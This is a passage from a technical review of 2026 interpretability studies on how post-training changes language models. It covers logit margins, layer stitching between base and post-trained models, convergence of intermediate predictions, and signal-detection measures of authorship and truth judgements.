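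Copying the late MLP outputs also copies the results of earlier layers' work, so the experiments show which places can carry the missing support, but not where it first arises or whether the late MLPs amplify it. Copying the state at the layer where the answer was strongest under the logit lens was not clearly better than copying it at a random other layer between 40% and 90% of the model's depth. The advantage ranged from 0 to 22 percentage points, and no difference was statistically clear after correction for multiple tests.

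A model may not retrieve a fact in any single place. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) searched for the smallest sets of layers that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B need to produce a fact about a subject. The sets often skipped layers, and several different sets could produce the same fact.

### The right first token and the wrong answer

These recovery rates are for a single token. Ruscio and Thompson also applied the answer-raising edit during generation, but only at the first token, and let the model write the rest without it. The first token was right in 82.7% to 92.5% of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0%.

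That is still far more than the 2% to 5% that were correct without the edit. Part of the gain is automatic, because a one-token answer is complete once that token is in place. For longer answers, the first token is also a strong hint about the rest.

When a model ranked the right token first without the edit, it went on to give the right full answer in 76% to 88% of cases, according to the published counts. After the edit, the figure was at most 35% to 45%. It seems that a model that reaches the first token unaided usually has the rest of the answer available too, and that forcing the token doesn't supply the rest when it is missing. Lowering the competing token as well made little difference to full answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised first-token recovery from 84.6% to 90.5%, but full-answer accuracy fell from 38.0% to 36.9%.

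Models also make this kind of error without any intervention. In about 80% of the near misses that Yeom and colleagues counted, the first token matched an accepted answer but the reply then went wrong. For example, the model writes "Adam Levine" when the answer is Adam Smith. The margin at the first token can't distinguish the two names. In post-trained models with at least 70 billion parameters, 77% to 83% of these replies matched an accepted answer for at least two tokens, like "George Washington Carver" for "George Washington". The models gave the second token a probability close to 1 in such cases, so the probabilities at that position wouldn't have indicated an error either. Summing the log probabilities of all the tokens in each full answer, as the chart-reading study did, would include the tokens where the names differ.

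### A state normalised twice

The first version of *On the Tip of the Tongue*, from March 2026, contained an error that is easy to make in any study of margins. The software returned the last state with the final normalisation already applied, and the experimenters' code applied it again before computing the logits. Hugging Face warns in *Model outputs*, part of the documentation for its widely used library, that some models normalise the last state before returning it.

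Normalisation rescales the state and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Repeating the rescaling alone would be nearly harmless, but applying the weights twice exaggerates the entries with large weights. For example, the state could be (1, 1) and the learned weights 2 and 0.5, with unembedding vectors of (1, 0) for token A and (0.8, 1) for token B.

| | State | Logit of A | Logit of B | Margin |
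|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised once | (2.00, 0.50) | 2.00 | 2.10 | −0.10 |
| Normalised twice | (2.74, 0.17) | 2.74 | 2.37 | +0.38 |

The second normalisation turns a narrow loss for A into a win, although the model itself would write B.

In the real models, the top token computed from the doubly normalised state matched the model's own top token on only 16% (Qwen2.5-3B) to 88% of test questions. The first version reported that raising the answer's support almost never changed Qwen2.5-3B's choice, and divided models into those limited by weak answers and those limited by strong competitors. In the corrected version, the same edit fixes 90.7% of Qwen2.5-3B's failures, and Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn the division. They also changed the prompts and the set of failures, so the extraction error may not explain the whole difference.

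The check computes logits from the extracted state and compares their top token with the model's own. Ruscio and Thompson now do this on 50 questions per model, and the top tokens match in 96% to 100% of cases. In the Qwen3 models, every mismatch was an exact tie in the model's own logits. Comparing top tokens is a better test than correlating the two sets of logits, because even states that had been normalised twice gave average correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 in the eight main models.

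## Exchanging late layers between a base model and its post-trained version

Ruscio and Thompson copied states between two runs of the same model. Copying also works between a base model and its post-trained version, because post-training changes the weights but not the number of layers or the length of the vectors. When the two models choose different tokens, an experimenter can copy states between them to test which part of the network is responsible.

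Researchers often study the later layers, where they have found directions linked to refusal, instruction following and the assistant's persona. But a late layer's output also depends on what it receives from earlier layers. If a late layer raises a token's logit after post-training, the cause may be its own new weights or a state that only the post-trained early layers produce. Zhou (2026), in *Instruction Tuning Changes How Upstream State Conditions Late Readout*, separates these two causes by combining each model's early layers with each model's late layers.

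### Four runs at the first disagreement

Both models start from the same prompt and always write their top token. They produce identical text until, at some step, their top tokens differ. Zhou measures the margin at that step:

margin = logit of the post-trained model's token − logit of the base model's token

For example, the base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2 7B begin their answers to "What causes the seasons?" with the same three tokens. The base model's next token is "axis" and the post-trained model's is "tilt", so the margin at that position is the logit of "tilt" minus the logit of "axis".

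The margin is thus measured against the token the base model would have written, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess in advance which tokens matter. The preceding text is also the same for both models, so their states line up position by position. However, a hybrid of the two models may prefer a third token, which this margin would not detect.

To keep the positions aligned, Zhou gave both models plain text without the chat format that post-trained models normally receive. The two models first disagreed at the first token of the reply in 31% to 60% of cases, depending on the pair.

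The late stack starts at about 60% of depth. It runs from layer 19 (59%) to layer 31 in the 32-layer models, and starts at layer 22 of 36 (61%) in Qwen 3 4B and layer 38 of 64 (59%) in Qwen2.5 32B. In each hybrid run, Zhou replaces the states entering one model's late stack with the other model's states, then runs the remaining layers as usual. Because the states are replaced at every position, this is equivalent, in the 32-layer models, to attaching the first 19 layers of one model to the last 13 of the other.

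There are four combinations, two of which are the unmodified models. They give two measures of what the post-trained late stack does:

effect on base states = margin(base states, post-trained late stack) − margin(base states, base late stack)

effect on post-trained states = margin(post-trained states, post-trained late stack) − margin(post-trained states, base late stack)

interaction = effect on post-trained states − effect on base states

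If the late stack had the same effect regardless of its input, the two effects would be equal, so the interaction would be zero. If it worked only with its own model's early layers, the effect on base states would be zero.

### What each half contributes

Zhou ran this test on five pairs of models with the same 600 prompts. Half of the prompts were conversational, a quarter asked for a particular format, and a quarter concerned safety. At most 14 prompts for any pair produced no usable disagreement.

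On average, the post-trained late stack raised the margin by 0.759 logits on base states and by 2.439 on post-trained states. The interaction was therefore 2.439 − 0.759 = 1.680 logits, with a 95% interval of 1.604 to 1.756. These increases multiplied the odds of the post-trained model's token by about 2.1 on base states and 11.5 on post-trained states.

| Pair | Interaction | Difference between the unmodified models |
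|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.30 | 4.00 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.46 | 3.94 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.85 | 5.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.53 | 6.44 |

The interaction was positive in all five pairs. This matters more than the narrow interval, because the interval reflects uncertainty about the prompts and gives little indication of how other models would behave.

The margins of the unmodified models differed by 4.991 logits on average. Together with the two late effects, this also gives the effect of the early states. Exchanging only those must account for 4.991 − 2.439 = 2.552 logits when the late stack is the base model's. The next table sets the unmodified base model to zero:

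| Early states from | Base late stack | Post-trained late stack |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | +0.76 |
| Post-trained model | +2.55 | +4.99 |

The post-trained model's late stack alone produces 15% of the total difference in margin, its early states alone produce 51%, and the remaining 34% appears only when both are used together. *Represented but misread* also finds part of the difference between checkpoints in early layers, but on a task that needs separate discussion.

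Zhou mostly describes the interaction as the late stack depending on the early states. But the arithmetic is symmetrical, so one could equally say that post-trained early states have a larger effect when they feed into a post-trained late stack (4.23 logits) than when they feed into a base one (2.55). The interaction therefore can't be assigned to either half alone.

All four runs use the post-trained model's final normalisation weights and unembedding, so differences in margin between runs can't come from a change in these weights. Using the base model's instead made little difference. The two effects were then 0.784 and 2.488, and the interaction was 1.704.

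But the final scale can still vary between the runs, and this could create an interaction without any change of preference. Suppose the base late stack gives a margin of −2 on base states and +1 on post-trained states, and the post-trained late stack simply doubles every margin:

| Early states from | Base late stack | Post-trained late stack | Effect of the late stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −2 | −4 | −2 |
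| Post-trained model | +1 | +2 | +1 |

The interaction is +3, although the post-trained late stack has no preference of its own and only strengthens whatever the early states favour.

A pure change of scale can't explain the main result. On base states the margin is usually negative at first, because the base model prefers its own token. Doubling a negative margin lowers it, but the post-trained late stack raised it by 0.76. A change of scale may still explain part of the interaction, and one of Zhou's other tests looks more like the invented example. In that test, which used 5,889 disagreements, mostly from questions about facts and mathematics, the post-trained late stack lowered the margin by 1.18 logits on base states. The interaction was +1.81, so the same late stack raised the margin by about 0.64 on post-trained states. Freezing the final scale, as described for entropy neurons, would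 distinguish a stronger preference from a larger scale.

### Other positions and other comparators

The first disagreement isn't a typical position. It is a place where exchanging the whole model changes the top token, so the difference in margin there is bound to be positive, and the parts that add up to it are likely to be larger than elsewhere. Zhou therefore repeated the measurement at other positions in the four smaller pairs:

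| Where the margin was measured | Interaction | Share of the first result |
|---|---|---|
| First disagreement | 1.794 | 100% |
| Random later disagreement, text by the post-trained model | 1.190 | 66% |
| Random later disagreement, text by the base model | 0.836 | 47% |
| Random later disagreements, both kinds of text equally | 1.005 | 56% |
| Before the disagreement, same two tokens | 0.059 | 3% |

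The 56% figure is probably closer to the value for an ordinary disagreement, but it excludes the many tokens on which the models agree.

The 3% figure is harder to interpret. Zhou takes it as evidence that the effect depends on a real choice between the two tokens and doesn't appear for an arbitrary pair. That seems right, but the test changes two things. Before the disagreement, "tilt" and "axis" may both be poor continuations, so we would expect little separation between their logits in either model. The models also agree on the next token there, so these positions aren't selected for a large difference between the models. The low figure therefore doesn't show how much of the original effect came from selection.

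Zhou also dropped the requirement that the models share a history. One model wrote a reply, and Zhou compared the two models' next tokens after 4, 8 and 16 tokens of it, keeping only the positions where these differed. The interaction was 1.51 logits in text from the post-trained models and 1.49 in text from the base models. It was positive in all four pairs for both kinds of text, so the result isn't confined to the opening of a reply.

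Comparing margins between two conditions can also mislead when each condition uses a different comparator. If the margin of "tilt" over "axis" is 3 in one condition and its margin over "Earth" is 1 in the other, the difference of 2 logits could arise entirely because "Earth" is a stronger competitor than "axis", with the logit of "tilt" unchanged. Using one comparator for both conditions, as Zhou does across the four runs, avoids this problem, but that comparator may no longer be the token either model would have written.

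A late stack never receives another model's states during training, so it might also respond unpredictably to them in a hybrid. Several checks make this less likely. Moving the states gradually from the base model's to the post-trained model's increased the effect smoothly, and patching a model with its own states reproduced its original output exactly. Zhou also tried changes of the same size with their entries shuffled and their signs randomised. These produced only 0.31 times the original effect, but some of the interaction may still come from disturbing the states by that much in almost any direction.

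### From 60% of depth down to the last layer

A late stack of 13 layers is a large part of a 32-layer model, so Zhou moved the boundary towards the output to see how much of the interaction remained. When the late stack was only the last three layers (from layer 29 in a 32-layer model, or 91% of depth), 52% of the interaction remained. With only the last layer (layer 31, or 97%), 23% remained.

These are high shares for so few layers. The last layer is one of 13 in the late stack and accounts for almost a quarter of the interaction. The shares must fall towards zero as the boundary nears the output, because a late stack with no layers has no effect. They also can't be used to locate the source of the relevant information, since nearly the whole network is "early" when the boundary is at 97% of depth.

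When only MLPs are swapped, in groups of neighbouring layers, swapping the middle group changes the winning token more often than swapping the late group. Putting post-trained MLPs into a base model made the post-trained model's token win in 25.6% of cases for the middle group and 18.8% for the late group. Putting base MLPs into a post-trained model made the base model's token win in 28.2% of cases for the middle group and 21.5% for the late group. For the last three layers alone, the share was 8.8%.

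Middle MLPs more often determine which token wins, but late MLPs seem to add most to the margin in normal runs. In an unmodified post-trained model, the late MLPs supported the model's token by 0.99 logits, and the middle ones by only 0.14.

Late MLPs need the right input to do this. When placed in a base model, they raised the margin by an average of 0.004 logits, but they changed the winner in 18.8% of cases. An average near zero can combine large rises with large falls, so an experimenter who reported only the average would wrongly conclude that the swap did nothing.

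Zhou then used a crosscoder to look for features in the last MLPs that contribute to the interaction. A crosscoder is a trained dictionary that describes the states of two models as sums of a few shared features, here about 64 at each token. Zhou ranked the features by how much removing them changed the margin, then removed the top 200 from the runs with a post-trained late stack. This reduced the interaction of the final layers by 48% in Llama, 37% in Qwen and 26% in Mistral, while removing random features didn't reduce it. The OLMo crosscoder reproduced the model's states too poorly to use.

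Adding the features back had a smaller effect. When Zhou copied their values from the unmodified post-trained model into the hybrid with base states, the margin rose by 0.49 logits, about 8% of the gap between the hybrid and the unmodified model. This percentage doesn't contradict the earlier one, because they have different denominators, but together they suggest that the features are only one part of a wider mechanism. Replacing the base model's MLP computations from the middle up to the final layers raised the hybrid's margin by 1.71 logits, of which only 0.13 passed through the selected features.

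Another test examined the missing early contribution as a whole. In five descendants of Llama 3.1 8B, Zhou took the difference between the descendant's states and the base model's as they entered layer 31 (97% of depth). Adding the full difference to the base states restored 97% of the missing margin, but this is close to the trivial case of a swap after the last layer, since only one layer remains to run. Using only 256 directions of the 4,096-dimensional state restored 71%, which is more informative. Random changes of the same size restored almost nothing. Differences taken from the wrong descendant also helped somewhat, so several kinds of post-training partly share these directions.

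### Training for instructions and training for mathematics

An interaction might appear after any further training because early and late layers adapt to each other. To test this, Zhou compared descendants of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned different things. OpenMath2 was trained on solutions to mathematics problems, and the instruction-tuned descendants were trained to act as assistants. Zhou also made two models by training the base model further on ordinary text, one on computer code and the other on biomedical writing. Both predicted new text from their field better than the base model did, so the training had worked.

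| Descendant of Llama 3.1 8B | Prompts | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned models | Instructions | +0.959 |
| Instruction-tuned models | Mathematics | +1.670 |
| OpenMath2 | Mathematics | −0.154 |
| Continued training on code | Instructions | −0.002 |
| Continued training on biomedical text | Instructions | +0.018 |
| Continued training on biomedical text | Biomedical | +0.283 |

OpenMath2's late stack has a large effect but shows almost no interaction with the early layers. On mathematics prompts, it raised the margin by 3.43 logits on states from the base model's early layers and by 3.28 on states from OpenMath2's own. In the instruction-tuned models, the late stack's effect depends much more on the early layers it was trained with.

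When OpenMath2 is tested only with its own early states, the late effect is 3.28 logits, and an instruction-tuned model could give a similar figure. The run with base states is needed to tell the two apart. Zhou recommends it for any study that attributes a difference between two versions of a model to late layers.

Zhou's suggested explanation is that following instructions requires the model to recognise what kind of response a prompt calls for, such as a refusal, a list or a short answer. Early layers would have to work this out before late layers could act on it. For mathematics, the base model's early layers may already compute most of what is needed, and training on solutions may mainly change how the late layers use the result. This is plausible but untested, and OpenMath2 is only one model. The released models also differ in training method and amount of training data, not just in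 the content of that data.

The biomedical model also had a small interaction on biomedical prompts. Training on a subject can therefore make early and late layers depend on each other, at least for text on that subject, so the contrast isn't simply between instructions and everything else.

Post-training usually happens in stages, often starting with supervised fine-tuning on example replies, then training on preferences between replies, and sometimes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Zhou measured the interaction across two series of released checkpoints, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, at the positions where the base and final models first disagree. It was already present after supervised fine-tuning and was near its final level after preference training. Each checkpoint includes the effects of all earlier stages, so these measurements don't isolate what any one stage contributed.

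Models from two later training stages can be quite compatible. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) made a similar four-way exchange between the supervised and final versions of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers. On addition problems, Dalton measured the margin between the digit that would be correct if a carry changed and the digit that was actually correct. Dalton replaced the states of the eight tokens before the calculation with states from a problem with the opposite carry, testing all four combinations of which version produced the states and which received them.

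The interaction was −0.025 logits at layer 27 (84% of depth) and −0.058 at layer 28 (88%), and both 95% intervals included zero. Which version had produced the states made little difference. This evidence is thin because the figures come from only 15 pairs of problems, and in a separate test on 64 controlled problems, the replacement at layer 27 didn't move the margin towards the new digit. The study also compares two stages of post-training on one narrow task, so it doesn't conflict with the large interactions between base and instruction-tuned models.

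### When a model settles on its prediction

The late layers of post-trained models also have more left to do. One way to measure this is to read a prediction from each layer with the logit lens and calculate how far it is from the model's own final prediction. The distance is the KL divergence:

distance at a layer = Σ_i p_i(layer) × ln(p_i(layer) / p_i(final))

The distance is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, the layer gives each a probability of 50%, and the model's final probabilities are 90% and 10%. The distance is then 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.51 nats. It is zero when the layer's probabilities match the final ones.

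In six pairs of base and post-trained models, the post-trained model's intermediate predictions stayed farther from its final prediction until later layers. This difference from the base model is called the convergence gap. The gap remained when the comparison covered only steps with similar final confidence, entropy and margin between the top two tokens. This control was needed because a more confident final prediction could produce a gap by itself, since an early layer that gives no token a high probability is farther from a final probability of 99% than from one of 60%.

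The chat format accounts for about half of the gap. When four pairs of models processed the same text, written by the post-trained models, the gap was 1.18 nats with the chat format and 0.55 without it. Matching the final confidence reduced these gaps to 0.55 and 0.20. The result is weaker for text written by the base models, where the gaps were 0.61 and 0.43 nats before matching and 0.03 and 0.01 after, although the matching was less exact.

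Swapping MLPs tests whether late layers cause the delay. Five pairs exchanged the MLPs in roughly the last 40% of their layers while processing the same text, and the distance was then averaged over the last fifth of the layers:

| Pair | First swapped layer | Post-trained MLPs in the base model | Base MLPs in the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 of 34 (59%) | +0.61 | −0.82 |
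| Qwen 3 4B | 22 of 36 (61%) | +0.49 | −1.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 32 (59%) | +0.31 | −0.29 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19 of 32 (59%) | +0.18 | −0.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 19 of 32 (59%) | +0.12 | −0.27 |
| Average | | +0.34 | −0.51 |

Putting post-trained MLPs into the base models made them settle later, and the reverse swap made the post-trained models settle earlier. Random changes of matching size moved the distance by 0.003 nats, compared with 0.327 for the real MLPs in the same test, so the delay isn't a general reaction to disturbed late layers.

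A robustness check with 600 prompts and several groups of layers gave a less clear result. Putting late base MLPs into post-trained models again lowered the distance, by 0.63 nats. The reverse swap raised the distance in base models by only 0.07 nats (95% interval −0.05 to 0.19), so its effect may be zero. Swapping the MLPs just before the late group also lowered the distance in post-trained models, by 0.38 nats. Late MLPs had the largest effect in both directions, but they don't seem to be the only source of the delay.

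The asymmetry is similar to Zhou's result for margins. Taking the post-trained late MLPs out of their own model has a clear effect, much larger than that of putting them into a base model. The two measures differ, however, because a token can lead at every layer while the distance falls from 2 nats to zero. A model that settles later may therefore have had the same top token throughout.

### From one token to a whole reply

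Zhou scored the hybrids at a single position and didn't let them generate text freely, so the main results show which of two tokens a hybrid favours at that position, but not what it would go on to generate.

To test whether one token matters for the rest of an answer, Zhou inserted the token that the post-trained model prefers at the first disagreement and scored only the text after it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the rate of correct answers rose by 15.7 percentage points, so this one choice can considerably affect the rest of the answer. Because the token is inserted directly, the experiment tests the token's importance rather than the behaviour of a hybrid.

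The interaction lasts beyond a single token. Zhou scored the hybrids on fixed continuations of up to eight tokens, and the interaction stayed positive throughout. But fixed continuations can't test what happens when a hybrid generates a different token and continues from it.

In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) generated whole replies with hybrids of base early layers and post-trained late layers. They found that the text was mostly fluent and the behaviour was closer to the base model's.

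One test of the MLP swaps used free text. Gemma 3 4B wrote replies with its own MLPs and with its base model's MLPs in layers 20 to 33 (starting at 59% of depth). The swap lowered the replies' average score for sounding like an assistant from 4.73 to 3.93, and direct comparisons favoured the original model's reply in 95% of 225 cases. The modified model also followed formatting instructions in 28 of 68 cases, compared with 39 for the original.

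The swap did not clearly reduce Gemma's accuracy. It answered 29 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly instead of 31, and 37 of 40 reasoning problems instead of 34. With so few questions, either difference could be due to chance. Gemma was a favourable case, picked in advance because the swap had a strong effect on when it settles. In the other pairs, the effects on free text were less consistent, especially when post-trained MLPs went into a base model.

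## Judging authorship and truth before and after post-training

Zhou's margins compare the tokens that two models prefer, and neither token has to be correct. When a question has a known answer, an experimenter can also measure whether post-training makes the margin more accurate, and whether the model already had the information it needed. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) measures both in six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions.

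The models judged whether a human or an AI had written a German text, and whether short English statements were true. The German texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. For authorship, the margin was the log probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human), with the spellings of each word pooled. Laubrock averaged this margin over both orders of the two options in the prompt, because the order alone could change most answers. The OLMo 2 base model answered "KI" for 89% of the chat messages with one order and for none with the other.

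### Separating sensitivity from a lean

Margins can fail at this task in two ways. AI texts may not get higher margins than human texts, or they may do so while the model favours the same answer for every text. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on human perception, gives each problem its own number. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of text. The criterion, c, measures its general lean towards one answer. If H is the share of AI texts that the model calls AI, and F is the share of human texts that it calls AI, then

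d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A model with H = 84% and F = 50% has a d′ of 1 and a c of −0.5, so it leans towards "AI". A model with H = 50% and F = 16% also has a d′ of 1, but its c is +0.5, so it leans towards "human". Both have the same accuracy, 67%, on a balanced set of texts. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues describe a real pair like this. When Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had to decide whether a request called for a software tool, their accuracies were 65% and 64%, but Gemma rarely used the tool and Phi used it most of the time.

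These formulas break down if a model gives the same answer to every text, because z(0%) is infinite. Laubrock therefore computed d′ from the margins themselves:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text has a higher margin than a randomly chosen human text. At 50%, d′ is zero. Here are three invented models and four texts:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
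| AI text 1 | +2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| AI text 2 | +0.5 | −2.5 | −5.0 |
| Human text 1 | +1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Human text 2 | −2.0 | −5.0 | −2.5 |
| Correct answers | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| AI–human pairs in the right order | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| d′ | +0.95 | +0.95 | −0.95 |

Model 2 is Model 1 with 3 subtracted from every margin. It answers "human" every time, but the order of the texts and d′ are unchanged. Model 3 also answers "human" every time, but its margins are higher for human texts than for AI texts, so its d′ is negative. A lean can't cause this, because it adds the same number to every margin and so keeps their order. A d′ clearly below zero therefore means that something typical of human texts pushes the margin towards "AI", or that something typical of AI texts pushes it towards "human".

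This d′ also avoids part of the scale problem that entropy neurons create, though a scale that varies from text to text could still reorder the margins. Changing the temperature doesn't affect d′ when the margin comes from one fixed position. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that temperature changed both sensitivity and lean, but that study scored answers the models had generated, and temperature changes which answers they generate. Cacioli also found that the scores of right and wrong answers had unequal spreads. This makes z(H) − z(F) vary with the lean, which is another reason to prefer the AUC.

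A model's lean towards yes or no is much easier to fix than a wrong ranking of items. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes models whose yes–no margins ranked items well but were offset from zero. Correcting this single offset raised accuracy from 50% to 81% in a 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 85% to 94% in an 8-billion-parameter one. Dong and colleagues shifted the lean of four models by training each on the outputs of a steered copy of itself, with no significant change in sensitivity. Neither method would help Model 3, whose margins rank items in the wrong order.

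### The models could have recognised the texts

Laubrock trained linear probes on the models' states at the last token of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the network. The probes' median d′ was 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the news and 3.70 for the textbook summaries, the last of which is close to the method's maximum for that set. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well on the chats (1.73) and were nearly perfect on the other texts, so the task didn't require deep understanding.

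The models' own answers were far worse. The table gives d′ before and after post-training, with the same plain prompt:

| Model | Chats | News | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | +0.48 → −0.34 | +0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → +0.07 | +1.64 → +0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | +0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → +0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
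| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | +0.07 → −0.07 | +0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | +0.60 → +0.04 | +0.01 → +0.39 |

Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). This average is more reliable than the results for individual cells. Across three versions of the prompt, the mean drop was 0.29, but d′ fell with all three versions in only 8 of the 18 cells.

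A negative d′ here describes the order of the margins and doesn't mean that the models wrote many wrong answers. In 23 of these 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so a different order would change little in what the models write.

Post-training also changed the sizes of the margins. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. An ideal observer would shift its log-odds between these two cases by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 2.77. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, and five of the six post-trained models by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of that difference arose because post-trained models had more extreme margins in general. The stated share mostly changed the lean, as the theory predicts (c changed by 1.19 on average and d′ by 0.14).

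A possible reason for the wrong order is that most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI in the chats, where the AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. Laubrock suggests that the models may have picked up an outdated stereotype of AI writing, but the data aren't enough to test this. Probes trained on the news also put the chats in the wrong order, which shows that no single set of cues works everywhere.

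### Negated statements, where post-training helped

The truth task paired statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" with similar statements containing "not". Every version of OLMo 2 and Apertus was nearly perfect on the plain statements. Several of the six base models failed on the negated ones, although probes on the states of all six reached the highest measurable d′, 4.54.

| Model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
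|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |

(The Gemma base models are weaker evidence, because they gave "True" and "False" only about a fifth to a quarter of the probability.)

The failing models may have ignored the "not". A probe trained on plain statements in the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models put negated statements in the wrong order, as it would if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe got the order right. Post-training made little difference on a third set of statements, about miscellaneous facts, where most base models' answers were already nearly as good as the probes'.

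The direction of the change may depend on what the training data contain. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's fine-tuning data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true or false, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test this, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of the original conversations plus about 2,000 authorship judgements of German news articles. With correct labels, d′ rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chats. With random labels, d′ stayed between −0.21 and +0.03 on all three.

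Results on the chats got worse because the retrained models' margins followed the scores of a probe that Laubrock had trained on news in the original base model (correlation 0.68), and this probe ranks the chats the wrong way round. The training therefore seems to have made the model use information it already contained, even where that information is misleading. This doesn't explain the original drop, because fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone didn't reproduce it.

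### Early weights, later positions

To locate these changes, Laubrock used the same exchange of lower and upper layers as Zhou, known as stitching, but with the boundary at many different depths. The two versions were the base model and its checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which most of the change appeared. Both models have 32 layers. The hybrids in the table have base layers at the bottom and fine-tuned layers above:

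| Task and model | Layers from the base model | Hybrid d′ | Base d′ | Fine-tuned d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, Apertus | First 8 (25%) | +0.59 | +0.43 | −0.04 |
| Authorship, OLMo 2 | First 16 (50%) | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.50 |
| Negation, Apertus | First 8 (25%) | 4.15 | −0.87 | 4.15 |
| Negation, Apertus | First 16 (50%) | −0.94 | −0.87 | 4.15 |
| Negation, OLMo 2 | First 8 (25%) | 3.76 | 0.63 | 3.20 |
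| Negation, OLMo 2 | First 16 (50%) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 3.20 |

On the textbook summaries, restoring the early base layers undid the damage to authorship judgements, even though all the later layers were still fine-tuned. Putting only the first 8 fine-tuned layers into the base model for Apertus, or the first 6 (19%) for OLMo 2, was enough to cause the damage. For negation, the repair survived when the first 8 layers came from the base model and vanished when the first 16 did, so most of it lies in layers 9 to 16 (28% to 50% of depth).

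Stitching has its own side effects. Apertus with only its first layer taken from the fine-tuned model scored +0.73, better than either original model. On the chats, using base weights in the early layers removed the effect of fine-tuning, but using fine-tuned weights only in those layers didn't produce it. The method shows which weights are enough to transfer a difference to another network, but is weaker evidence of where the model computes that difference.

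Laubrock also copied states between the versions at chosen positions of the prompt. At layer 16 (50%), copying the states of the question and answer cue after the textbook summary transferred the whole difference, while copying the summary's states changed almost nothing. In OLMo 2, the base model's states at the question and answer cue raised the fine-tuned model from −0.50 to +0.04. From layer 14 (44%) on, positions after the text carried the difference in both models. Below layer 14, the text's own states contributed in Apertus but not in OLMo 2.

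The negation results look similar in the upper half. In all four models that Laubrock traced, the positions after the statement carried the repair from about the middle of the network onward. Lower down, the states of the statement alone transferred 82% of the repair at layer 12 (38% depth) of OLMo 2, but never more than 45% in the other three models. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, in a way that the base model's upper layers could use.

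*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) swaps the stored states of the context between fine-tuned and base models, which can transfer or remove a fine-tuned behaviour. Here too, a handful of positions account for most of the shift.

A difference in the final margin therefore need not originate in late layers. In OLMo 2, the state at the last position alone carried 89% of the negation repair at layer 20 (63%), although the weights responsible are mostly in layers 9 to 16.

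### Probes and patches that peak at different layers

Information that a probe detects in one layer can also have its largest effect on the answer when copied at another layer. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, studied sentences such as "John told Mary to leave", where Mary leaves, and "John promised Mary to leave", where John does. Picking the nearest name gives the right answer only for the first kind. Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered only 25% of questions about the "promised" kind correctly, although a probe on its states found the right name in 90% of cases.

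They then copied the states of both names and the verb "leave" from another sentence of the same kind. The lift is the share of answers corrected by a donor that the model handled correctly, minus the share corrected by one it got wrong. For the "promised" questions, it was largest at these layers:

| Model | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for patching | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B base | 7 (44%) | 9 (56%) | +0.24 |
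| Qwen3 0.6B base | 18 (64%) | 18–20 (64%–71%) | +0.21 |
| Qwen3 0.6B Instruct | 16 (57%) | 26 (93%) | +0.37 |
| Qwen3 14B Instruct | 17 (43%) | 27 (68%) | +0.19 |

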